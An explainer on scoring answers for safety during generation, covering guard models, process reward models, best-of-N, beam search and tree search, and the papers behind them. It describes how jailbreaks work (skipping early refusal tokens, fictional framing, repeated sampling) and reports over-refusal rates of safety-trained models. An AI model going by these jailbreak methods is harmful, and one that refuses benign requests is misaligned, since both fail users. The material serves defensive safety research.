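# Safety reward models for best-of-N selection and search at generation time

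## Safety reward models and search at generation time

A safety reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how safe the answer is. Most are language models modified to output a score instead of text. Developers mainly use them in training, where the score determines which behaviour is reinforced, and as filters, where a low score blocks a finished answer. They can also use the score during generation. The system then writes several answers, or several beginnings of an answer, and uses the scores to choose which text reaches the user. This leaves the language model unchanged but takes more computation per answer. Researchers call this inference scaling or test-time scaling, and most of their work on it is about mathematics and code.

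The language model that writes the answers is called the "policy model", a term from reinforcement learning. A "scorer" is any model that rates outputs, whether for safety or quality.

### Why there is anything to choose from

A policy model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The new state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness is in the draw. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000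 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and higher values make less likely tokens more probable. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge early, which can matter a lot for safety. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models with ordinary safety training refuse almost automatically in their first few tokens. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, often works by getting the model to start its response without those tokens, after which it tends to comply.

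In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often random sampling changes a model's compliance with harmful requests. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A separate language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. Some of this variation is noise. At temperature zero, where sampling should have no effect, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label across seeds, which Larsen attributes to floating-point variation on the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1.0, roughly 13% to 24% did. The unstable requests were concentrated in areas where it is unclear what counts as harmful. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly nine in ten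 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

For a minority of requests, the same model produces both safer and less safe answers, so a scorer that can tell them apart can pick a safer one. Choosing among samples changes little for the rest, where the safety of the answers is stable. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of this variation remains under attack.

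Drawing more varied answers raises the chance that at least one is safe. If each answer to a prompt is unsafe with probability q, independently of the others, then all N answers are unsafe with probability q^N. With q at 0.7, eight draws leave about a 6% chance of having no safe answer to pick. With q at 0.99, ninety draws still leave about a 40% chance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula from the attacker's side, where a 1% chance of an unsafe answer grows to about 60% over ninety attempts. They also ran a version of this with Llama 2-7B, which gave no harmful answer to any of 50 unmodified requests on a single try, according to an evaluator model that checked for refusals and rated how specific and convincing each answer was. When they drew 100 answers per request, half the requests produced at least one that the same evaluator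 counted as harmful. Drawing many answers can therefore turn up rare unsafe answers as well as rare safe ones, so the result depends on how well the scorer tells them apart.

### Scoring a finished answer and an unfinished one

An outcome reward model rates a finished answer, while a process reward model (PRM) rates a partial answer after each reasoning step or, in some designs, each token. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a classifier that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe, and the probability it assigns to "safe" can serve as a score. These categories overlap. For example, *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the guard model Llama Guard 3 1B as a PRM by applying it to partial answers.

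Suppose a user asks a harmless question about how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the policy model answers in two steps, first "pour in white vinegar" and then "add some bleach". Vinegar and bleach together give off chlorine gas. An outcome reward model reads the whole answer and might return 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A PRM might return 0.90 after the vinegar step and 0.05 after the bleach step. Both models detect the danger, but the PRM also shows which step introduced it, so a system using the PRM could have dropped the answer at that step.

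The 0.90 is right as a judgement on the step itself, since vinegar in a kettle is fine. But if the policy model nearly always goes on to suggest bleach, the step is a bad one to continue from. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that learn whether a step is correct in itself from those that learn how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. The second kind of score is arguably the one needed to steer a search.

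### Three ways to search

The kettle question makes a small tree, with two possible first steps and two ways of finishing each. The scores are invented.

| First step | Score so far | Second step | Score of the finished answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pour in white vinegar | 0.90 | Add some bleach | 0.05 |
| Pour in white vinegar | 0.90 | Boil it with the lid open | 0.80 |
| Use a shop-bought descaler | 0.70 | Follow the packet, rinse twice | 0.95 |
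| Use a shop-bought descaler | 0.70 | Double the dose to save time | 0.40 |

Best-of-N draws N complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't use the "score so far" column and needs one scorer call per answer. If the four finished answers are equally likely, two draws include the best one 44% of the time, and eight draws include it 90% of the time. The scores don't influence the draws, so a policy model that rarely writes the good answer will need many of them.

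Beam search scores partial answers during generation. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes a repeated cycle in which the policy model proposes several next steps for each partial answer, the PRM scores them, and only the best few are kept. If beam search keeps only one branch on this tree, it picks the 0.90 step over the 0.70 step, drops the descaler, and ends with the boiled vinegar at 0.80. It misses the best answer because it doesn't return to dropped branches. Keeping two branches lets it find that answer, which scores 0.95, but takes six scorer calls.

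Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) evaluates a partial answer by completing it and scoring the result. Zhang and colleagues list four stages. Selection follows the tree to a promising partial answer, expansion adds a possible next step, rollout has the policy model finish the answer, and backpropagation passes the final score back to every partial answer on that path. In this example, once the search has tried all four endings, the vinegar branch averages 0.425 and the descaler branch 0.675, so further effort goes to the descaler branch even though its first step looked worse. Most of the compute goes to rollouts, because the policy model has to write whole answers to evaluate a partial one.

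Real search trees have far more branches, and the size of a step depends on the method. A step is a titled block of reasoning in STAIR and a single token in Saffron, Qiu and colleagues' method.

### From mathematics to safety

The approach developed in work on mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite early work by Cobbe and colleagues and by Uesato and colleagues, who trained scorers on maths problems, had a model write many solutions to each problem, and returned the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues later trained a process reward model (PRM) on human labels for individual solution steps.

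Mathematics suits this kind of search because its answers can be checked, so researchers can easily label training data and see at once whether the search helped. Solutions are also easy to compare with one another. If twenty out of thirty-two end in 14, then 14 is probably right. This majority vote, called self-consistency in the literature, needs no scorer, but it fails when the model gets a problem wrong more often than right. A good scorer helps in those cases because it can pick out a correct solution however rare it is.

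Two good responses to the same safety prompt may not share a sentence, and they have no final answer to count in a vote. Qiu and colleagues give this as one reason why beam search and MCTS, which do well on reasoning tasks, reduced unsafe responses less than best-of-N did with the same compute in their jailbreak tests. This explanation seems incomplete, since plain best-of-N doesn't take a vote either. Their other explanation, that calling the process reward model (PRM) at every step takes a lot of compute, fits the measurements more directly.

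Voting on a coarser question, such as whether to refuse, would only select what the model usually does with a prompt. Under a successful jailbreak the model usually complies, so the vote would favour the unsafe answer.

The other big difference between maths and safety is how refusals score. A maths model that declines to answer gets no marks, whereas "I can't help with that" is a safe reply to any prompt. A scorer that measures only safety will therefore always rate this refusal highly, and a system could return it every time without searching. A scorer for general helpfulness errs in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues note that, on a harmful request, detailed instructions can score much higher than a refusal. It is hard to refuse when refusal is warranted and still answer properly the rest of the time.

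*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines over-refusal as the rejection of benign prompts that merely resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 models. Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign prompts and complied with only 0.3% of harmful ones. A safety figure is hard to interpret without an over-refusal figure. These results compare different models, so they don't show what happens when a developer makes a single system stricter.

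### Measuring safety and cost

The most common safety metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts for which a judge rates the returned answer unsafe. The judge is normally another language model, and the choice of judge can affect the ASR more than any other factor. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a less common language, they got an ASR of 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model assessed the content of the answers. Many of the answers counted as successes by the first method only translated the request back into English.

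Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of attempts counted. Attack studies often count an attack as successful if any of several answers to a prompt is unsafe. A best-of-N defence draws several answers but shows the user only one, so its ASR should count only that one. ASR figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same prompts, judge and counting rule, and they seldom do.

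The StrongREJECT benchmark scores harm on a graded scale. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that earlier evaluators put too much weight on whether a model refused and too little on whether the answer would help someone with bad intentions. Its judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. In the formula given in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a refusal has a harm score of 0, and any other answer scores the average of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The goodness score is one minus the harm score, so higher is safer. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has a harm score of 0.625 and a goodness score of 0.375. A vague, unconvincing answer rated 1 on both scales gets a goodness score of 1.0, the same as a clear refusal.

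Compute per answer is measured in TFLOP (10^12 arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 TFLOP to generate a 100-token answer, excluding the prompt. A 1-billion-parameter scorer that reads the finished answer once adds 0.2 TFLOP. If the same scorer rates ten candidate tokens at every position, it processes 1,000 tokens and uses 2 TFLOP, more than generating the answer took, even assuming it never re-reads earlier text. TFLOP doesn't measure waiting time. Best-of-N can generate its N answers in parallel, while beam search has to finish each step before starting the next.

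Two practical questions remain. The first is how much safety improves with each increase in sampling, say from one answer to eight, or from eight to sixty-four. The second is whether scoring is efficient enough to run on real traffic. Most of that traffic is harmless, but unless something else has already picked out the dangerous prompts, the system has to generate and score extra answers for every prompt.

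## Training a model to score safety

A scorer learns from judged examples, and the source of the judgements determines what the score means. Guard models learn from texts labelled safe or unsafe. STAIR and ARMOR are methods for models that reason about safety before they answer. STAIR has the policy model rate its own finished answers, while ARMOR has a separate language model compare each reasoning step with a known correct one.

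### A guard model's probability as a score

Llama Guard is a language model that writes its label as a word, "safe" or "unsafe". Developers train it on labelled examples with the usual language-model loss, −log p(correct label), which is small when the model gives the right word a high probability. A filter needs only the word. To get a score, the software reads off the probabilities of both words:

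r = p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If the guard assigns a probability of 0.60 to "safe", 0.20 to "unsafe" and the remaining 0.20 to all other tokens, then r is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The guard can produce this score without further training.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and can become less safe as training improves their mathematics. Qwen3-0.6B generated eight responses to each prompt, and the guard scored each one. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforced the responses that scored above their group's average. The model's safety average fell from 48.2% to 37.0%. This measure combines the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, which only sound dangerous, so lower is better.

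ThinkSafe used this method only for comparison. Its own method uses the guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, as a yes/no filter on training data. The policy model receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction to refuse it, and the guard discards any response it labels unsafe. The model then trains on the remaining responses without the instruction. This lowered the safety average to 29.7% in about a seventh of the time.

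The filter helped little without the instruction. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. The safety average was 21.3% after training, compared with 19.6% before training and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. If each response passes with probability α, a prompt is kept with probability α^5, so a prompt the model handles safely half the time is kept only 3% of the time. The training set therefore consists mostly of prompts the model already handled well.

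Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged the test responses, so it could wrongly accept an unsafe response for training and then count a similar one as safe in the test. Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with a different guard, WildGuard, and got almost the same result (29.8% for Qwen3-0.6B). But the original filter rejected fewer than 5% of the responses to harmful prompts for each of the four Qwen3 models it was first used on, so replacing it could hardly have changed the result much.

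The score r also measures how confident the guard is in its label, not how harmful the answer is. A mildly unsafe answer and a catastrophic one have the same label in training, and both may score near 0.01. Two safe answers may score 0.97 and 0.99 just because they are phrased differently. This doesn't matter much for a filter with a cut-off at 0.5, but best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, so these small differences can determine what the user sees.

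### Ratings from a search tree

STAIR needs no outside scorer. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to put its final answer in a separate block after its reasoning steps, and then ran Monte Carlo tree search on each training prompt. Whenever the search completed an answer, the model rated that answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and labelled it safe or unsafe. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, these ratings become H (helpfulness) and S (safety), and the reward is

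R = S·H + 2S

The extreme cases show how it ranks answers.

| Final answer | S | H | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe and unhelpful, such as a bare refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and helpful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

In STAIR's formula, helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, since good instructions for doing harm are worse than vague ones. Adding the safety score S and the helpfulness score H instead would give a refusal and a detailed set of dangerous instructions the same total, zero.

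Zhang and colleagues derived the formula from a list of requirements. They assumed that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, so that ∂R/∂H = F(S) for some function F. Helpfulness should count in favour of safe answers and against unsafe ones, so F(S) must have the same sign as S. They also wanted R to reduce to plain helpfulness, up to a constant, at some fixed safety level C₁, and to plain safety at some fixed helpfulness level C₂. These conditions hold exactly when

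R = F(S)·H + S − C₂·F(S) + c

with F(0) = 0 and F(C₁) = 1. The choice F(S) = S, C₁ = 1, C₂ = −1 and c = 0 gives S·H + 2S. The last requirement was that every safe answer should beat every unsafe one. Rewriting the formula as S(H + 2) shows that it does, because H + 2 is always between 1 and 3 and R therefore has the same sign as S.

This guarantee covers only finished answers. A partial answer's value is the average score of its sampled completions, and averaging can rank a less safe line of reasoning above a safer one. Suppose one line of reasoning always ends in a refusal, which gives it a value of 1. Another ends in a helpful unsafe answer with probability p and in a helpful safe one otherwise, so its value is 3(1 − p) − 3p, or 3 − 6p, which is more than 1 whenever p is below one third. A line of reasoning that ends in an unsafe answer a quarter of the time would therefore score higher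 than one that always refuses.

The same arithmetic can make the model refuse too much. If the model wrongly rates as unsafe more than a third of its good answers to a harmless but alarming question, refusing gets a higher value than answering. *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested STAIR on the harmless XSTest prompts. The model answered 86.0% of them after its initial fine-tuning, but only 71.6% after three rounds of training on preferences taken from the search trees. Mistaken self-ratings would explain this drop, but the paper didn't test for the cause.

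### From values to a trained scorer

Zhang and colleagues didn't train their PRM to predict the values directly. They formed pairs of partial answers to the same prompt, at the same depth in the tree and with clearly different values, and trained the PRM to score the better one higher. The two partial answers need not share any earlier steps. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

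L = −log σ(r(x, s_w) − r(x, s_l))

Here x is the prompt, s_w is the partial answer with the higher value, s_l is the one with the lower value, and r is the PRM's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that s_w is better. The loss is 0.13 if the PRM scores s_w two points higher than s_l, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores s_w two points lower.

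The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt would leave it unchanged. The scores can rank candidates for one prompt, but no score marks where an answer becomes safe. A search guided by such a PRM will always have a top-scoring candidate, even if all the candidates are unsafe. A guard probability at least has a natural cut-off, so a system could use it to check the top-scoring candidate.

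The training set had about 70,000 pairs, taken from the trees built during all three rounds. Each round used 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 general ones, and the last two rounds also used jailbreak prompts. The PRM began as a copy of the final 8-billion-parameter policy model, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. It trained for one pass through the data in batches of 256, or roughly 270 updates. Some pairs consisted of complete answers, which best-of-N has to compare even when they have different numbers of steps. Beam search compares partial answers of equal depth.

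The model assigns all these labels itself. Zhang and colleagues say that having the model reason before it rates makes the ratings more reliable. The outside evidence is indirect and comes from GPT-4o, which judged the policy model's answers to jailbreak prompts. The mean goodness score rose from 0.65 to 0.88 over the three rounds of training on self-labelled pairs, so the labels must carry information about safety. Labelling individual steps seems to help a little. With equal numbers of training samples from the same trees, training on pairs of steps gave a goodness score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for pairs of whole answers.

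Self-rating can't catch a harm that the model fails to recognise, and a PRM that starts from the same weights may well miss the same harms. When Zhao and colleagues tested STAIR with Adversarial Reasoning, an automated attack that keeps revising a prompt until it works, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. They attribute such failures to the model misreading what the user actually wants.

### Steps with known answers

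A jailbreak writer starts with a harmful goal and then disguises it. Zhao and colleagues use this to create reasoning steps that have a correct answer. For part of their data, they take a known harmful request, pick a random strategy from a library of attack strategies, and have a language model use it to rewrite the request, so both the strategy and the goal are known. They also take existing jailbreak prompts and have a language model infer both, keeping an example if the inferred goal is unsafe. The "ground truth" for these prompts is therefore a model's guess. For harmless prompts, they label the strategy "no strategy used" and use the prompt itself as the goal.

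The policy model learns to identify the strategy, state the user's real intent, check that intent against a written safety policy, and then answer, in that order. To collect labels, Zhao and colleagues sample several versions of each step, and GPT-4o scores each version against the known answer. They continue sampling only from the best and worst versions. Each response has separate scores for the strategy, the intent, the safety verdict and the final answer. If the gap between the best and worst versions of a step is large enough, the two form a preference pair. Zhao and colleagues train the policy model further on these pairs, then train a PRM on the preference data.

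ARMOR's labels measure whether a step is correct, while STAIR's measure how good the outcomes that follow it tend to be. Suppose a prompt asks for a scene from a play in which a swindler reads out the email he sends to bank customers. The known strategy is fictional framing, and the known goal is a phishing email. In ARMOR, a step that concludes "the user wants help with dialogue" gets a low intent score, whatever comes after it. In STAIR, the same step could get a good value if the model usually went on to refuse anyway.

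Correct steps also seem to lead to better results. Zhao and colleagues found that a higher-scoring step tended to be followed by another, and that the strategy step's score predicted the final answer's score. When they trained a model without the strategy step, it complied with 13.1% of prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, compared with 1.6% for the full model. This result supports including the strategy step, but it doesn't show whether a PRM trained on step labels is better than one trained on outcomes.

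The method requires a GPT-4o judgement for every sampled step and attacks whose disguise is already known. It also assumes that a prompt's wording determines its intent, so a real playwright's prompt would still be labelled "phishing" if it used exactly the same words as the swindler's.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The process reward models in STAIR and ARMOR learn from partial answers. Ordinary reward models and guard models mostly learn from finished answers, but they return a number for any text, so they can be used unchanged on partial answers, as Qiu and colleagues do with Llama Guard.

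Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested how well ordinary reward models score partial replies. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of paired replies in which one reply is marked as preferred. They cut both replies at the same length and checked whether the reward model scored the opening of the preferred reply higher. It did for 57% of pairs cut at 5 tokens and 60% of pairs cut at 50 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

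The scorer's errors are partly due to the openings themselves, which often contain little information about how the reply will end. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the openings in place of human readers. These models picked the opening of the preferred reply less than 45% of the time after 5 tokens and less than 65% after 50. By this measure, the reward model did better than they did on the shortest openings.

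Xie and colleagues say that a good PRM should have "score consistency": if one complete answer scores at least as high as another, then each of its openings should score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. They prove that a search guided by such a scorer finds the best answer even if it chooses one token at a time. But the condition is too strict for most real trees. In the kettle example, following the descaler packet (0.95) scores higher than boiling the vinegar (0.80), so the descaler step must score at least as high as the vinegar step. But boiling the vinegar scores higher than doubling the descaler dose (0.40), so the vinegar step must score at least as high as the descaler step. The two steps must therefore tie, which leaves the search with no basis for choosing between them, and the proof works only if there are no such ties. It is therefore better to treat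 score consistency as a goal to approximate.

To approximate it, they cut each preference pair at several random lengths and train a new scorer on the shortened pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each shortened pair keeps its original label, which will sometimes be wrong, since a better reply can have a worse opening. They therefore have a reference reward model, trained on complete replies, rate the shortened pairs as well. If it disagrees with the label, they drop the pair. The remaining pairs get a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's preference:

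H = −(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)), with p = σ(|difference in reference scores|)

A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of about 1.4, and a difference of 5 gives about 25, so pairs whose openings already clearly differ dominate the training.

The reference model is itself an outcome reward model, so its scores for openings are also in question. Xie and colleagues defend the choice by noting that such models agreed with the stand-in readers more than 65% of the time at every length. A bigger drawback is that the filter removes the training pairs that would be most useful for search. In the kettle example, the descaler step looks worse than the vinegar step but leads to the best answer. The filter would drop this pair because the reference model would prefer the vinegar step, contradicting the label.

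The new scorer still helped when it guided a beam search over chunks of text. With Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4 judged the guided reply at least as good as the unguided one in 74% of cases, compared with 68% for the original reward model. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 70% and 66%. Gains were smaller when the scorer guided the choice of each token. The tests covered general quality in dialogue, summarisation and reasoning, so the evidence for safety scorers is indirect.

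Safety may be easier than general quality to judge from the opening of a response, because an answer that starts with an apology is probably a refusal. Answers that sound responsible before they comply are harder to judge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a jailbroken model agrees to help, stresses that people should use deepfake technology responsibly, and then gives a method for faking videos of public figures. A scorer that rated this response after two sentences could easily misjudge it.

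### Scoring the reasoning or the final answer

With reasoning models, a developer also has to decide which part of the response to score. STAIR's self-ratings cover only the final answer. If a model worked through a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then refused, the response would get the same reward of 1 as a plain refusal. ThinkSafe's guard checks the reasoning too. ARMOR scores the reasoning and the answer separately, but its reasoning scores measure accuracy, so a step that correctly spells out a harmful intent gets full marks.

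Harmful reasoning matters more or less depending on who can read it. Zhao and colleagues assume a hosted service that hides the reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read all of it.

A model can also reason wrongly and still give a safe answer. Zhao and colleagues report that ARMOR's answers were always safe when it identified the intent correctly, and usually safe even when it didn't, because the later policy check caught some of the errors. A scorer that reads only the answer would miss these errors in identifying intent, and the next prompt with the same disguise might get past the policy check.

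Lee and colleagues' 2026 experiments show that responses with identical final answers can have very different effects on safety when a model trains on them. They removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but left the refusals unchanged, so a scorer that reads only final answers would rate both versions of the training data the same. The safety average of the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model was 33.7% without the reasoning and 19.1% with it, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version was 44.4% without and 29.5% with. Qwen3-0.6B went slightly the other way, with 27.0% without reasoning and 29.6% with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupts what the model has learned, but they didn't isolate the cause. They also cite earlier work, SafeChain, which found that suppressing the reasoning at generation time can make answers safer.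 The experiments don't show how often a model writes harmful reasoning before a safe answer.

Another method in the comparison, DirectRefusal, trains a model on refusals that all come with the same piece of reasoning. On the StrongREJECT prompts, it cut Qwen3-0.6B's rate of harmful responses from 66.5% to 11.8%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%.

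## Best-of-N selection of whole answers

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independently drawn answers, is the usual baseline for more elaborate searches, including Saffron.

### What a perfect scorer could achieve

Suppose the scorer rates every safe answer above every unsafe one. Best-of-N then fails only if all N answers are unsafe, which has probability q^N if each draw is unsafe with probability q. Getting this down to a target δ takes

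N ≥ log δ / log q

draws. For a 1% failure rate, that means 7 draws if q is 0.5, 44 if q is 0.9, and 459 if q is 0.99. When safe answers are rare, a tenfold drop in their frequency raises the required N about tenfold.

Each prompt in a benchmark has its own q, and the benchmark's failure rate is the average of q^N over all prompts. As N grows, this rate falls much more slowly than the average q raised to the power N. In the table, half the prompts have a q of 0.5 and half have a q of 0.99.

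| N | Failure where q = 0.5 | Failure where q = 0.99 | Average failure | Prediction from a single q of 0.745 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.961 | 0.512 | 0.308 |
| 16 | under 0.001 | 0.851 | 0.426 | 0.009 |
| 64 | under 0.001 | 0.526 | 0.263 | under 0.001 |
| 256 | under 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.038 | under 0.001 |

A developer who measured a 74.5% failure rate on single answers and assumed that all prompts were alike would expect a failure rate of about 1% at N = 16. The actual rate would be 43%. Using a single failure rate q for all prompts always underestimates the best-of-N failure rate when prompts differ, because q^N is a convex function of q, so its average across prompts is at least its value at the average q.

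The first few draws solve the easy prompts, so the remaining failures are mostly hard prompts. *More Bang for the Buck*, a 2026 paper on repeated attempts under a fixed budget, shows that after n failed rounds, a problem with success chance p per attempt has a weight among the remaining failures proportional to its original weight times (1 − p)^n. In the example, hard prompts account for two thirds of failures after one draw and 99.6% after eight. The first draw succeeds on 25.5% of prompts, but a ninth would succeed on only 1.2% of those still failing.

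### Why the published curves flatten

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem for a set of maths and coding problems and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Coverage is the accuracy best-of-N would achieve with a perfect scorer. It often rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples doubled. The formula c ≈ exp(a·k^b) often fit the results, where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are fitted constants.

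In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why average failures can follow a power law even though q^N predicts an exponential fall. For both maths problems and repeated attempts to get past models' refusals, they found that failure fell exponentially on each individual problem or prompt, while the average was proportional to N^(−b). They proved that, under mild conditions, this power law holds for large N exactly when the density of single-attempt success chances p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. The power law therefore requires enough very hard problems, and b depends on how densely their success chances cluster near zero.

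For best-of-N on safety, p is the chance that one answer is safe. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally common across prompts, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(N + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many draws. If more prompts have p near zero and b is 0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many. The failure rate in the two-group example above eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law, because no prompt in it is harder than q = 0.99.

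Llama 3 8B was the same kind of exception in the attack data. Its curve fell faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the attacks succeeding on every prompt within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very hard cases. A defense might improve similarly fast if every jailbreak left the model a reasonable chance of giving a safe answer.

Later theory also attributes the slow curves to hard cases. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a power law in a simplified linear model, assuming independent attempts and a perfect check. Once the model has no systematic prediction error, the exponent depends only on the tail of hard instances. *DecompRL* (2026) measures difficulty as the logarithm of the expected number of attempts and shows that the usual power-law fit implies a Gumbel distribution of difficulty. This distribution can arise when a problem has several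 sources of difficulty and the largest one determines how hard it is. Jailbreaks that combine several disguises might work this way, but that is a guess.

Estimating the hard tail requires many samples. If a model complies in all of 20 answers to a harmful request, its true chance of a safe answer could still be anywhere from zero to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Best-of-64 would almost always have a safe answer to choose from at 14%, but never at zero. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting a distribution to the success counts across all prompts, including those with no successes, and then simulating larger numbers of samples. On synthetic data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the average curve. A developer could use the same method to forecast best-of-N safety, though the forecast would depend on the assumed shape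 of the tail.

Coverage is also only an upper limit on the accuracy a real scorer can achieve. On competition maths, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44% by increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, but the largest gain in accuracy from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N makes some answers more likely to reach the user and others less likely. If no two answers have the same score, the new probability of an answer y is

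π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the chance that one draw scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the N draws beats y, and the second removes the cases in which y itself never came up.

The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π_N(y)/π(y)) over the answers that best-of-N returns. Here π(y) is the original probability, and a KL of zero means that nothing has changed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

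KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Earlier papers had used the right-hand side as the exact value. At N = 8, this bound is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20, using natural logarithms, while the actual KL for the four equally likely kettle answers is 1.04. As N increases, best-of-N settles on the top-scoring answer and the KL approaches its limit of log 4, or 1.39, but the bound keeps growing.

The bound is close when every answer is improbable, as with long, varied texts. It can be loose for refusals, because a model may often give the same stock refusal. If that refusal has a probability of 0.5 and scores highest, selecting it every time gives a KL of only 0.69.

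Researchers value a small KL because it suggests that the model keeps most of its original abilities, but a small KL doesn't imply safety. The bound is the same whether the scorer prefers safe or unsafe answers, and staying close to the original model is bad if that model is jailbroken and almost always complies.

A simpler limit is more informative about safety. Best-of-N can return only an answer it has drawn, and N draws are at most N times as likely as one draw to include a given kind of answer. With N = 8, a kind of answer that appears once in a million single draws can reach the user at most eight times in a million, however bad the scorer is. The limit also applies to good answers. If only 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are safe, best-of-8 can raise that share to at most 7.7%.

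Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the chance that the selected answer outscores a single fresh draw, with ties counting as half. The win rate is at most N/(N + 1), or 89% for N = 8, because the fresh draw has a one in N + 1 chance of being the best of all N + 1 answers. It measures only relative improvement on the scorer's own scale, so best-of-8 could have an 89% win rate on a prompt where every answer is unsafe.

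An alternative to best-of-N is to keep drawing answers until one scores at or above a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If each draw passes with probability w, this takes 1/w draws on average. They found that best-of-N gives a better win rate for the same KL divergence, but rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for the same compute.

Stopping early is attractive for safety because most harmless prompts would need only one draw. In the two-group example, a perfect scorer with a limit of 16 draws would have the same 43% failure rate as best-of-16 but use only about 8.4 draws per prompt. Because the method returns the first acceptable answer, small differences between safe answers' scores don't matter. However, it needs a meaningful threshold, which rules out a PRM trained only on comparisons, such as STAIR's.

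### Ranking answers by their step scores

A PRM scores every step, but best-of-N needs one score per answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three ways to get one: the lowest step score, the last step score, or the average of all step scores. Multiplying the step scores is also common. The table compares these four methods on three invented answers, assuming that each step score reflects only the quality of its own step.

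| Answer | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| B | four steps at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| C | ten steps at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

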